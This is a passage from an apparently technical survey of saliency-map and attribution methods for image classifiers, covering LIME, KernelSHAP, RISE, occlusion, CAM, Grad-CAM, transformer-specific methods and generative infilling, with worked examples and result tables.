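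Because the values are in bits, 2 bits means the same in two different heatmaps. Schulz and colleagues' estimate of the information is never lower than the true amount, which guarantees that if a region has zero bits and the network still classifies the noisy version correctly, the network did not need that region. They add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. In a photograph with several seals, for example, the search could discard all but one. The guarantee therefore shows that the remaining information is enough for the classification, but it doesn't identify everything that contributed to the original prediction. It also applies to positions in the intermediate layer. A unit there also responds to surrounding pixels, so zero bits at one position does not prove that the pixels beneath it were irrelevant.

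Opti-CAM, which Zhang, Torres and colleagues introduced in 2023, restricts the search further. A late convolutional layer produces many small grids of responses, called feature maps, and a well-known family of methods called class activation mapping adds them up with class-specific weights to form a heatmap. Opti-CAM finds the weights by optimisation for each image:

$$H = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}(u)$$

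$A_k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, and $u$ holds the numbers that the search adjusts, one per channel rather than one per pixel. At each step, the method enlarges $H$, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and moves $u$ in the direction that raises the class score.

This makes it hard for the search to produce an adversarial pattern, but the heatmap can only combine shapes already in the feature maps. Suppose two feature maps for the three-pixel network are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The best mask the search can find is then (1, 1, 0), with a score of 3. It can't find (1, 0, 0), because no choice of weights keeps pixel 1 without also keeping pixel 2.

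### Searching for the best deletion and insertion scores

If researchers judge heatmaps by their deletion and insertion scores, a search can aim for those scores directly. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, do this for networks that divide an image into patches. Their method uses no gradients in the main search. It tries out patches and keeps the one that works best at each step:

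1. Start from a blurred image. Restore each remaining patch in turn, and keep the one that gives the highest class probability. Repeat until the probability reaches 90% of its original value.
2. Put these patches at the top of the ranking, in the order in which the search found them.
3. To rank the rest, start from a black image and repeatedly restore the patch that gives the lowest class probability. The first patch restored in this way is the least important.

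Walker and colleagues optimise insertion first because the order of the first few patches largely determines the insertion score, while the deletion score depends on the whole order. This first stage needed an average of 48 patches on a network with 196 patches, and 6.5 on one with 49 larger patches.

The method then gives each ranked patch a value. It averages the insertion curve with the deletion curve turned upside down, and sets each patch's value to the rise in the averaged curve when that patch is added. These values may not match the ranking. For example, if the averaged curve is 0, 0.75, 0.75, 1, the three patches get 0.75, 0 and 0.25, which puts the third above the second. The method therefore fits the closest curve whose rises never increase from one patch to the next. In this example, the fitted curve is 0, 0.7, 0.85, 1, so the patches get 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and a small adjustment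 breaks the tie between the second and third.

Trying every remaining patch at every step would take 19,306 forward passes for 196 patches. Walker and colleagues reduce this to roughly 5,000 by using a heatmap from a faster method to pick 28 likely candidates at each step, so the result depends partly on that heatmap. Because the search chooses one patch at a time, it may also rank two patches too low if the network responds only when they appear together, since neither raises the probability alone.

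On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the method had an insertion score of 0.856, compared with 0.761 for the next best method. Its deletion score was 0.232, worse than the best rival's 0.196, which Walker and colleagues attribute to optimising insertion first. Because the method optimises insertion, its high insertion score isn't independent evidence of fidelity. They also report good results on other measures, including how well the heatmaps match object outlines, though they chose a setting of their method to suit that test.

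The method lost its advantage when the reference images changed. Schinagl and colleagues tested it on 50,000 photographs and averaged the scores over black, grey and blurred references. Transformer Input Sampling, which derives a set of masks from the network's internal outputs and weights each mask by the class probability that remains after masking, then did better on both insertion (0.638 against 0.611) and deletion (0.142 against 0.156). Schinagl and colleagues were promoting a third method of their own. A likely reason for the lost advantage is that the search had partly adapted to the particular blurred and black images it used.

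*Back to the Baseline* (2025) adds a reason for caution about which score the search optimises. It compared heatmap methods using nine reference images and found that deletion scores depended too much on the reference to be reliable, on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Insertion scores were steadier, though less so on the transformer. Schinagl and colleagues also warn that optimising these scores pixel by pixel can exploit fine artefacts, much as the unsmoothed masks did. Moving whole patches reduces that risk, but the heatmap can then be no finer than the patches.

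## Querying the model on many altered copies of one image

Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE run the target model on many altered copies of an image and use the class probabilities to estimate which regions mattered. Unlike most of the mask searches described above, they need only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so they work on any classifier that accepts new images, even one whose weights are secret.

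### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied DeconvNet to a trained classifier and also tried a simpler method. They placed a grey square over part of a photograph, recorded the probability of the correct class, moved the square and repeated. Plotting the probability at each position gives a heatmap in which the lowest values mark the most important places.

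In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and the most probable class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so looking only at that feature would have been misleading about which part mattered most.

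The result depends on the size of the square. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64-by-64-pixel square and moved it 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions if it stays inside a 224-by-224 image. A square that large can't separate two neighbouring details, while a much smaller one may hide too little to change the output. Bau adds that the square shape and grey filling are arbitrary. Occlusion also misses duplicated evidence. In the seal photograph described earlier, hiding one seal leaves the others in view, so the probability may hardly change wherever the square goes.

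### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues hide several regions at once and fit a simple formula to the results. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), produced the heatmaps in the wolf and husky experiment. It has four steps:

1. Divide the image into $d$ superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours.
2. Draw a random list $z$ of ones and zeros, one per superpixel. Grey out the superpixels marked 0 and record the class probability $f(z)$. Repeat many times.
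3. Give each copy a weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original image and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula to the recorded probabilities, for this image alone:

$$\min_a \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - a_0 - \sum_{i=1}^d a_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The coefficient $a_i$ is the heatmap value for every pixel in superpixel $i$. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected a few superpixels (ten in their image examples) and fitted coefficients only for those. In one example, Google's Inception network misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have.

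*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives defaults of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. In the implementation that *GLIME* (2023) describes, each superpixel stays visible with probability one half, so with 50 superpixels, nearly all copies hide between 15 and 35 of them. The copies closest to the original get the largest weights but almost never occur, so the fit is less local than the method's name suggests.

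Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that visible and hidden superpixels can't explain some behaviour, such as a classifier labelling sepia photographs "retro". The classifier's output may also be highly nonlinear, even near the original image. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) states that the coefficients are meaningful only if the formula approximates the target model's predictions. Users can measure how closely it does so on the sampled copies, and a LIME heatmap should come with the result.

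### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the regions are the players, and $v(S)$ is the target model's output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. The value for region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Equivalently, one can reveal the regions one at a time in every possible order, record how much the output changes when region $i$ appears, and average those changes.

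Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only additive values with three properties. First, the values plus a constant for the fully hidden image add up to the model's output. Second, a missing region gets a value of zero. Third, a region's value never falls if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before, whichever other regions are visible.

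An image with 50 regions has about $10^{15}$ subsets, far too many to try. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values with LIME's regression, but drops the distance weights and uses

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible regions. With four regions, a copy showing one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25, and a copy showing two gets 0.125. A nearly empty image therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME favours the nearly complete one. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the formula to match the target model exactly on those two images. Software can build this in as a constraint or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes, replace infinity with a million.

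This regression gives the exact Shapley values when it is fitted to all subsets. Fitting it to a random sample of subsets gives an estimate that approaches those values as the sample grows. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) use such noisy estimates to train an explainer network that predicts Shapley values directly.

KernelSHAP also needs background values, because the target model can't run with pixels missing. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the visible features. Computing it would require knowing what the hidden part of the picture probably contains. They simplify this by assuming that hidden features are independent of visible ones, so that values from other data can fill the gaps. If they also assume the model is linear, a single average value is enough. Neither assumption suits photographs, where a visible ear helps predict the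 pixels next to it. The uniqueness proof assumes the background has already been chosen, so it doesn't help with that choice.

### RISE

RISE avoids both superpixels and regression. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to cover the image, shift it by a random amount, multiply the image by it and record the class probability. After $N$ masks, the heatmap value at pixel $u$ is

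$$H(u) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(X \odot M_i)\,M_i(u)$$

This is an average of the masks, weighted by the probabilities they produced. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if the masks contain only ones and zeros, each pixel's value is the average class probability over the copies that keep it. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible patterns and avoids pixel-level noise, which might affect the output much like an adversarial pattern.

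ResNet-50 detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep, and the "cow" heatmap highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. Someone could test this explanation by adding more pictures of black sheep to the training data.

On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.142 and 0.662 for the sliding square. RISE used 8,000 copies per image and LIME used 1,000, so some of its advantage over LIME may come from the extra queries.

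### How the methods split an interaction

Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and the target model outputs 1 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. If A is revealed first, it adds nothing, and B then adds 1. In the opposite order, A adds 1. Each region's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, 0.5. KernelSHAP gives the same values because its two coefficients must sum to 1, and an equal split gives the smallest error on the copies that show only one region.

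For LIME, suppose that each hidden region halves a copy's weight. The four copies then have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the best-fitting formula is $-0.44 + 0.67 z_A + 0.67 z_B$. It predicts 0.89 for the full image and −0.44, an impossible probability, when both regions are hidden. If each hidden region multiplies the weight by $q$, both coefficients equal $1/(1+q)$. They range from 0.5, when all copies have equal weight, to almost 1, when only the copies nearest the original have much weight. The size of the coefficients therefore depends on $q$, a setting unrelated to the target model.

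The table adds a region C that has no effect, and a second model for which either A or B is enough:

| Method | Both needed: A, B, C | Either enough: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME, weight halved per hidden region | 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| RISE | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.75 |

Shapley values are identical for the two models, although the first needs both regions and the second needs only either one. They divide the credit fairly but don't show how the regions work together. Occlusion gives different maps for the two models, but the second model's map is blank. RISE gives even the irrelevant region a positive value, so only differences within its map are informative. When software rescales the colours to span each map's lowest to highest values, the two RISE maps also look the same.

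The choice of weights can matter more in larger models. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) explained a decision tree that used ten features and found that some effects had opposite signs under LIME's weights and the Shapley weights.

### Sampling error and the choice of regions

All of these methods except occlusion use random samples, so a second run gives a different heatmap. In RISE with 4,000 masks, about 2,000 keep any given pixel. If the class probability has a standard deviation of 0.5 across those copies, the pixel's value has a random error of about $0.5/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.01$. This error is small compared with the gaps of 0.25 in the table, but it can hide weak evidence, and halving it takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some RISE maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

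Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise. Later measurements suggest that this depends on the regions. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied LIME to a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types. They measured how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of regions, where 1 means the same order every time, and how much of the variation in the outputs the linear formula captured:

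| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit of the formula ($R^2$) | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

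A plain grid was much more repeatable than either kind of superpixel, probably because fewer regions leave fewer coefficients to estimate. When Telnoff and colleagues divided the page around the text boxes more finely, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62. But repeatability doesn't guarantee fidelity, since the last row of the table has high agreement and the best fit but the worst deletion score.

The classifier partly relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known shortcut in this dataset. Explanations that used text boxes as regions exposed this reliance, which superpixels often obscured.

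Superpixels suit objects better than lines of text, so documents are a hard case for them. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images with fixed superpixels. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten superpixels was 0.89, by a different measure that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Anyone using LIME can repeat this check on their own images by running LIME several times with new random samples.

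### Copies unlike real images

More queries reduce sampling error, but they don't make the altered copies more realistic. A model can behave differently on off-distribution inputs than on real images.

In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) gave a vision transformer a photograph of a goldfish with the fish blacked out and the background left visible. The network still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. The black area had the outline of the fish, and when Xie and colleagues added slight random noise to the hidden pixels, the probability fell to 0.005. Without the noise, a method like RISE would have attributed the high probability to the background, when it came from the shape of the black area.

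A generative model can fill the gaps with plausible content, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* does in a LIME variant called LIME-G. In the test from *Inpainting Insights*, however, LIME-G was less repeatable than ordinary LIME, with an agreement of 0.72, so more realistic copies don't necessarily make an explanation more stable.

Despite these problems, querying has an advantage over the gradient. Schinagl and colleagues point out that it measures actual changes in the output, including those that depend on several regions together. A gradient covers only tiny changes and can miss saturated features. If greying out a dog's face lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, that drop is a measured change in the target model's output, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from losing the face and how much from adding a grey patch.

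Methods that don't use a network's internals are also useful for comparison. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control when testing heatmap methods built for particular architectures. If such a method does no better than RISE, access to the internals has not improved its fidelity.

### Methods for vision transformers

ViT-CX and Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) adapt weighted masks to vision transformers. Both use the network's internal values to choose their masks, so they need access to more than its outputs.

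ViT-CX still edits pixels. Inside the standard network that Xie and colleagues used, each patch has a list of 768 numbers, and each position in the list gives a grid that they enlarge into a mask. Many of these masks are nearly identical, so merging similar ones leaves 63 on average. For each mask $M$, they add noise $\epsilon$ to the hidden area and correct for the noise's own effect:

$$s(M) = f_c(X \odot M + \epsilon) + \big[f_c(X) - f_c(X + \epsilon)\big]$$

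For the misleading goldfish mask, this gives 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012, where the uncorrected value was 0.973.

They also correct for how often each pixel appears in the masks. Suppose every mask scores 0.95, and one pixel appears in 40 masks and another in 20. Their totals are 38 and 19 only because the first pixel appears more often. Dividing each total by the number of appearances gives both pixels 0.95. The problem is common in vision transformers, which often recognise an object from any of several parts. In about 21% of ImageNet validation images, the average mask score was above 0.9. On DeiT, a variant of the standard transformer, leaving out this correction lowered the insertion score from 0.802 to 0.727, and leaving out the noise correction lowered it to 0.742.

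*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIS, which removes patches instead of filling them with replacement values. This works because a transformer accepts a list of tokens of any length. TIS groups the network's internal values into 1,024 patterns. For each pattern, it runs the transformer on only the 98 highest-ranked of the 196 patches. A patch's heatmap value is the average class probability over the runs that included it. TIS removes tokens after the network has added position information to them, so the remaining patches keep their places in the picture.

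Dropping tokens prevents a blacked-out region from forming the shape of a goldfish, but an image with half its patches missing may still be out of distribution for a network trained on complete images. The method doesn't directly apply to transformers such as Swin, which process patches in a hierarchy, and its maps can't be finer than the patches. A related method, Token Insight, removes tokens step by step to find the most critical ones. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) notes that Token Insight can't work on convolutional networks, which have no tokens to remove.

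TIS also shows how softmax can affect a heatmap. For a photograph labelled "kite", the network gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" only 0.0004. The "bald eagle" map highlighted the bird, but the "kite" map highlighted the background, probably because "kite" could gain probability only when the evidence for "bald eagle" disappeared. Englebert and colleagues could make the "kite" map highlight the bird too by removing softmax, but this made the maps less specific to the class.

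The ranking of these methods differs between studies. On DeiT, Xie and colleagues reported a better insertion score for ViT-CX (0.802) than for RISE (0.759). Englebert and colleagues, who replaced missing pixels with an average colour, found RISE (0.55) ahead of ViT-CX (0.51), and TIS ahead of both (0.57). Both teams found that ViT-CX had a better deletion score than RISE, so that result is better supported than any overall ranking.

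## Methods that use statistics or references from other images

KernelSHAP can take its background values from a dataset. Several other methods depend more heavily on other images, which they use to retrain part of the network, estimate what its units usually respond to, fill in missing pixels or provide a comparison. With some of these methods, using a different sample of images can change the heatmap even when the picture being explained and the classifier stay the same.

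### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps. Global average pooling then reduces each feature map to its average, and a final layer computes every class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight connecting feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out any constant term,

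$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The heatmap is $M^c$, enlarged to the size of the image. Its average is exactly the class score.

Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions with weights 3 and −1:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = 3A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

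Both feature maps average 1, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2, which is also the average of $M$. The top left corner raises the class score and the bottom row lowers it.

Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers instead. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a convolutional layer, the pooling step and a new final layer, and fine-tuned the network on 1.3 million labelled images. They reported that accuracy fell by 1–2% in most cases. The share of photographs whose top label was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

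Fine-tuning on different images would change the weights, and therefore both the CAM heatmap and the predictions. The heatmap thus describes the retrained model rather than the one someone set out to explain. Networks that already end in global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, don't need this retraining.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get the weights from gradients, which makes retraining unnecessary. They compute the slope of the class score with respect to every value in a feature map and average the slopes:

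$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

In a network built for CAM, the score depends on $A^k_{ij}$ only through the average of its feature map, so the slope is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, and so is the average slope. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every feature map, the two methods give the same heatmap up to scale before the ReLU. In the example above, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and the weighted sum is (3, 0) in the top row and (−0.5, −0.5) in the bottom row. The ReLU then sets the bottom row to zero.

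Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes. Without it, their error in locating the object for the top label rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The ReLU is therefore useful for locating objects, but it hides evidence against the class.

In networks with more layers after the feature maps, the slopes can differ between positions, and averaging them loses information. Suppose a feature map has four values, (1, 0, 0, 5), and the score is four times the first value. The slopes are (4, 0, 0, 0), their average is 1, and the heatmap is (1, 0, 0, 5). It is brightest at the last position, which has no effect on the score.

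On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the class saliency map. Grad-CAM's small advantage over CAM came from keeping the more accurate classifier, since CAM's retrained network got more labels wrong. Among the photographs with a correct top label, the box was good enough for about 64% with CAM and 62% with Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found rank correlations of 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so even Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with occlusion.

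A Grad-CAM heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and uses no images besides the one it explains. It can still reveal gender bias in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

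*Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) describes several later variants, including Score-CAM, which uses each enlarged feature map as a mask on the image and weights that map by the resulting class score. Score-CAM needs no gradients but requires a forward pass for every feature map.

### Signals and distractors

A large weight need not mark the place where the evidence lies, even in a linear model. Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, show this with two pixels. A quantity $y$, which the model should detect, appears only in pixel 1. A distractor $\varepsilon$, which could be the brightness of the lighting, adds equally to both pixels:

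$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = y\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The signal direction is (1, 0) and the distractor direction is (1, 1). A model that learns the weights (1, −1) recovers $y$ exactly, because $x_1 - x_2 = (y + \varepsilon) - \varepsilon$. With $y = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, the pixels are 5 and 3 and the output is 2.

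The gradient is (1, −1), so the class saliency map marks both pixels equally, although pixel 2 does not depend on $y$. The model needs pixel 2 to cancel the distractor. If the distractor direction were (1, 2) and the signal stayed the same, the right weights would be (1, −0.5). The weights therefore depend on the distractor as well as the signal.

To recover the signal direction, Kindermans and colleagues measure how each pixel varies with the model's output over many images. They call the result a pattern:

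$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

The model's output equals $y$ here, so the calculation needs images but no labels. If the distractor is unrelated to $y$, the covariance with the output is $\mathrm{var}(y)$ for pixel 1 and zero for pixel 2, which gives the pattern (1, 0).

Under the definition of fidelity used so far, the gradient is more faithful than the pattern, because the model does use pixel 2. Setting that pixel to zero changes the output from 2 to 5, so a person who trusted the pattern would wrongly expect a shadow over pixel 2 to make no difference. The pattern instead shows where the quantity the model detects appears in the picture. This is useful to know, but it depends partly on the images.

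Two methods build heatmaps from patterns. PatternNet runs a backward pass with patterns in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by its pattern. The table applies both to the same two-pixel model with three different samples of images:

| Distractor in the sample | Gradient | PatternNet | PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to $y$ | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
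| Rises by 0.5 on average when $y$ rises by 1 | (1, −1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Falls by 0.5 on average when $y$ rises by 1 | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The model gives the same output for any given image in all three rows, but pixel 2's value under PatternAttribution is zero in the first row, negative in the second and positive in the third. These maps depend on both the model and the data, so a reader who doesn't know the sample can't separate the two influences.

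A deep network needs a pattern for every unit. Because a ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently, Kindermans and colleagues fit one pattern to the cases where a unit's weighted sum is positive and another to the rest. Fitting the patterns on half of ImageNet's training set took three to four hours on four graphics processors (GPUs). Each heatmap then takes one backward pass. They report better explanations than earlier methods. Part of their evidence comes from removing image patches in the order the heatmap ranks them, which tests how the model responds to edits, not whether the pattern found the signal.

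### Baselines drawn from a dataset

With a black baseline, integrated gradients can't highlight black pixels. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes this as a general bias of constant baselines and recommends averaging over several baselines. This also works for DeepLIFT and Shapley values.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the baselines from the training data. Their method, expected gradients, gives input number $i$ the value

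$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, one picks a random training image $x'$ and a random point on the straight line from it to $x$, computes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between the two images, and averages the results over many draws. This single average covers both the choice of image and the choice of point, so one doesn't have to follow the whole line for every baseline. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for each published map, which took 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

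The values add up to the output for $x$ minus the average output over the reference images. In the saturated one-input network described earlier, integrated gradients at $x = 2$ gave 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the baseline was 0, 0.5 or 1. A sample containing these three baselines equally often gives 0.5. A sample of inputs at 1 and 3 gives 0, because the output is at its maximum for both.

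The same thing can happen with the polar-bear classifier that uses only snow. If the reference images are city streets, a polar-bear photograph gets a large total, which comes from the snow. If they are other animals in snow, the total is close to zero because the classifier gives all the images a similar output. Both maps are correct, but only the first shows that the classifier relies on snow. The map describes the model's behaviour relative to a particular set of images, so it is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which set.

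The reference images can also be noisy copies of the image itself, which *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* mentions as a common choice. This avoids the need for other data but only compares the image with its close neighbours. Real photographs are more varied, but averaging over them doesn't make every input realistic, because an input halfway between two photographs is a blend of the two.

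Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, but often by only 1–3%. The measures reused the same data, so their results are not independent, and the test included no photographs.

The method was mainly a tool for training networks whose heatmaps have a desired property, such as smoothness. One reference image per training image was enough, since the errors average out over many steps. Using more references takes more time and memory. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports 1.12 seconds per step and 14.57 GB of memory with 32 references on a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training for smooth heatmaps lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%.

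### Filling gaps with a generative model

Expected gradients take their references from unrelated pictures. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead replace missing pixels with content that fits the rest of the same picture. If $x_r$ is the removed region and $x_k$ is what remains, they want the average class probability over plausible contents of the gap:

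$$P(c \mid x_k) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_k)}\big[P(c \mid x_k, x_r)\big]$$

Nobody knows the true distribution $p(x_r \mid x_k)$, so a generative model trained on many photographs supplies the contents. The method, called FIDO, combines this generator with a search for each image:

1. Give every pixel a probability of staying in the picture, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks at random from these probabilities, and let the generator fill the removed pixels.
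3. Run the target model on the filled pictures.
4. Adjust the probabilities to keep the class score high while keeping few pixels.

After 300 batches, the probabilities are used as the heatmap. The search took about one minute per image on one GPU. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor results. Each mask either keeps a pixel or removes it completely, because the generator's input must specify which pixels are missing. Fong and Vedaldi's masks have fractional values. When Chang and colleagues combined such masks with the same generator, the result depended heavily on the threshold for treating a pixel as missing.

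They also tried the deletion game, but it produced more artefacts. They suspect this is because raising any other class's probability is enough to win it.

Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling the gaps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured how often a box around the marked pixels missed the object, and computed Dabkowski and Gal's crop score. This score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image minus the logarithm of the class probability when the contents of the box are enlarged to full size. Lower is better for both measures.

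| Filling | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blurred copy | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a trained generator) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network (a stronger generator) | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No heatmap, box in the centre of the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |

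The strongest generator gave the best crop score but the worst boxes. Chang and colleagues argue that its maps are too compact to match a box around the whole object. But the crop score rewards compactness, and a box in the centre of every image scored better than five of the six fillings. Chang and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance, using the strongest generator to fill the gaps. This favours the maps made with that generator, though maps from the other two context-based fillings also beat those from blur, noise or average colour.

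Phang, Park and Geras (2020) later found less benefit from generated fillings. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, they added fillings to an explainer network that draws masks for a fixed classifier. Localisation error rose from 36.1% without filling to 39.4% and 39.6% with two generators, although one generator improved the crop score (lower is better) from 0.04 to −0.03. They also point out that the generator Chang and colleagues used had learned to fill only rectangular holes, whereas the masks had irregular shapes.

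Chang and colleagues expect their method to improve as generators do. Better generators should produce fewer artefacts, but they can make another problem worse. If only the bear is kept from a polar-bear photograph, a good generator will paint snow around it, because polar bears usually stand on snow. The classifier that uses only snow will then output "polar bear" with high confidence, so the search will identify the bear as sufficient even though the classifier ignores it. A generator trained on zoo photographs might paint concrete instead, and then the bear would no longer be sufficient. The map can change while the classifier and photograph stay the same, because it describes how the classifier responds to scenes that are likely under the generator.

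This is the same disagreement as in the two-pixel example. The bear carries information about the snow, just as a pattern can give weight to a pixel because the pixel varies with the output. A grey filling would have kept the snow out, but the image would have been off-distribution. Running the search with both fillings is a simple check, since a region that matters under only one of them may matter because of the filling.

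FIDO's generator has no access to the classifier. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), the classifier guides the generator as it repaints a chosen region, until the classifier's decision changes to a target class. The rest of the image stays fixed, so the region's new content must account for the change. Guidance is difficult because the generator starts from a corrupted image unlike any in the classifier's training data, and on such images the classifier's gradients can point in unhelpful directions. The method therefore uses a generator whose intermediate images stay closer to real ones.

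### Comparing features with a reference group

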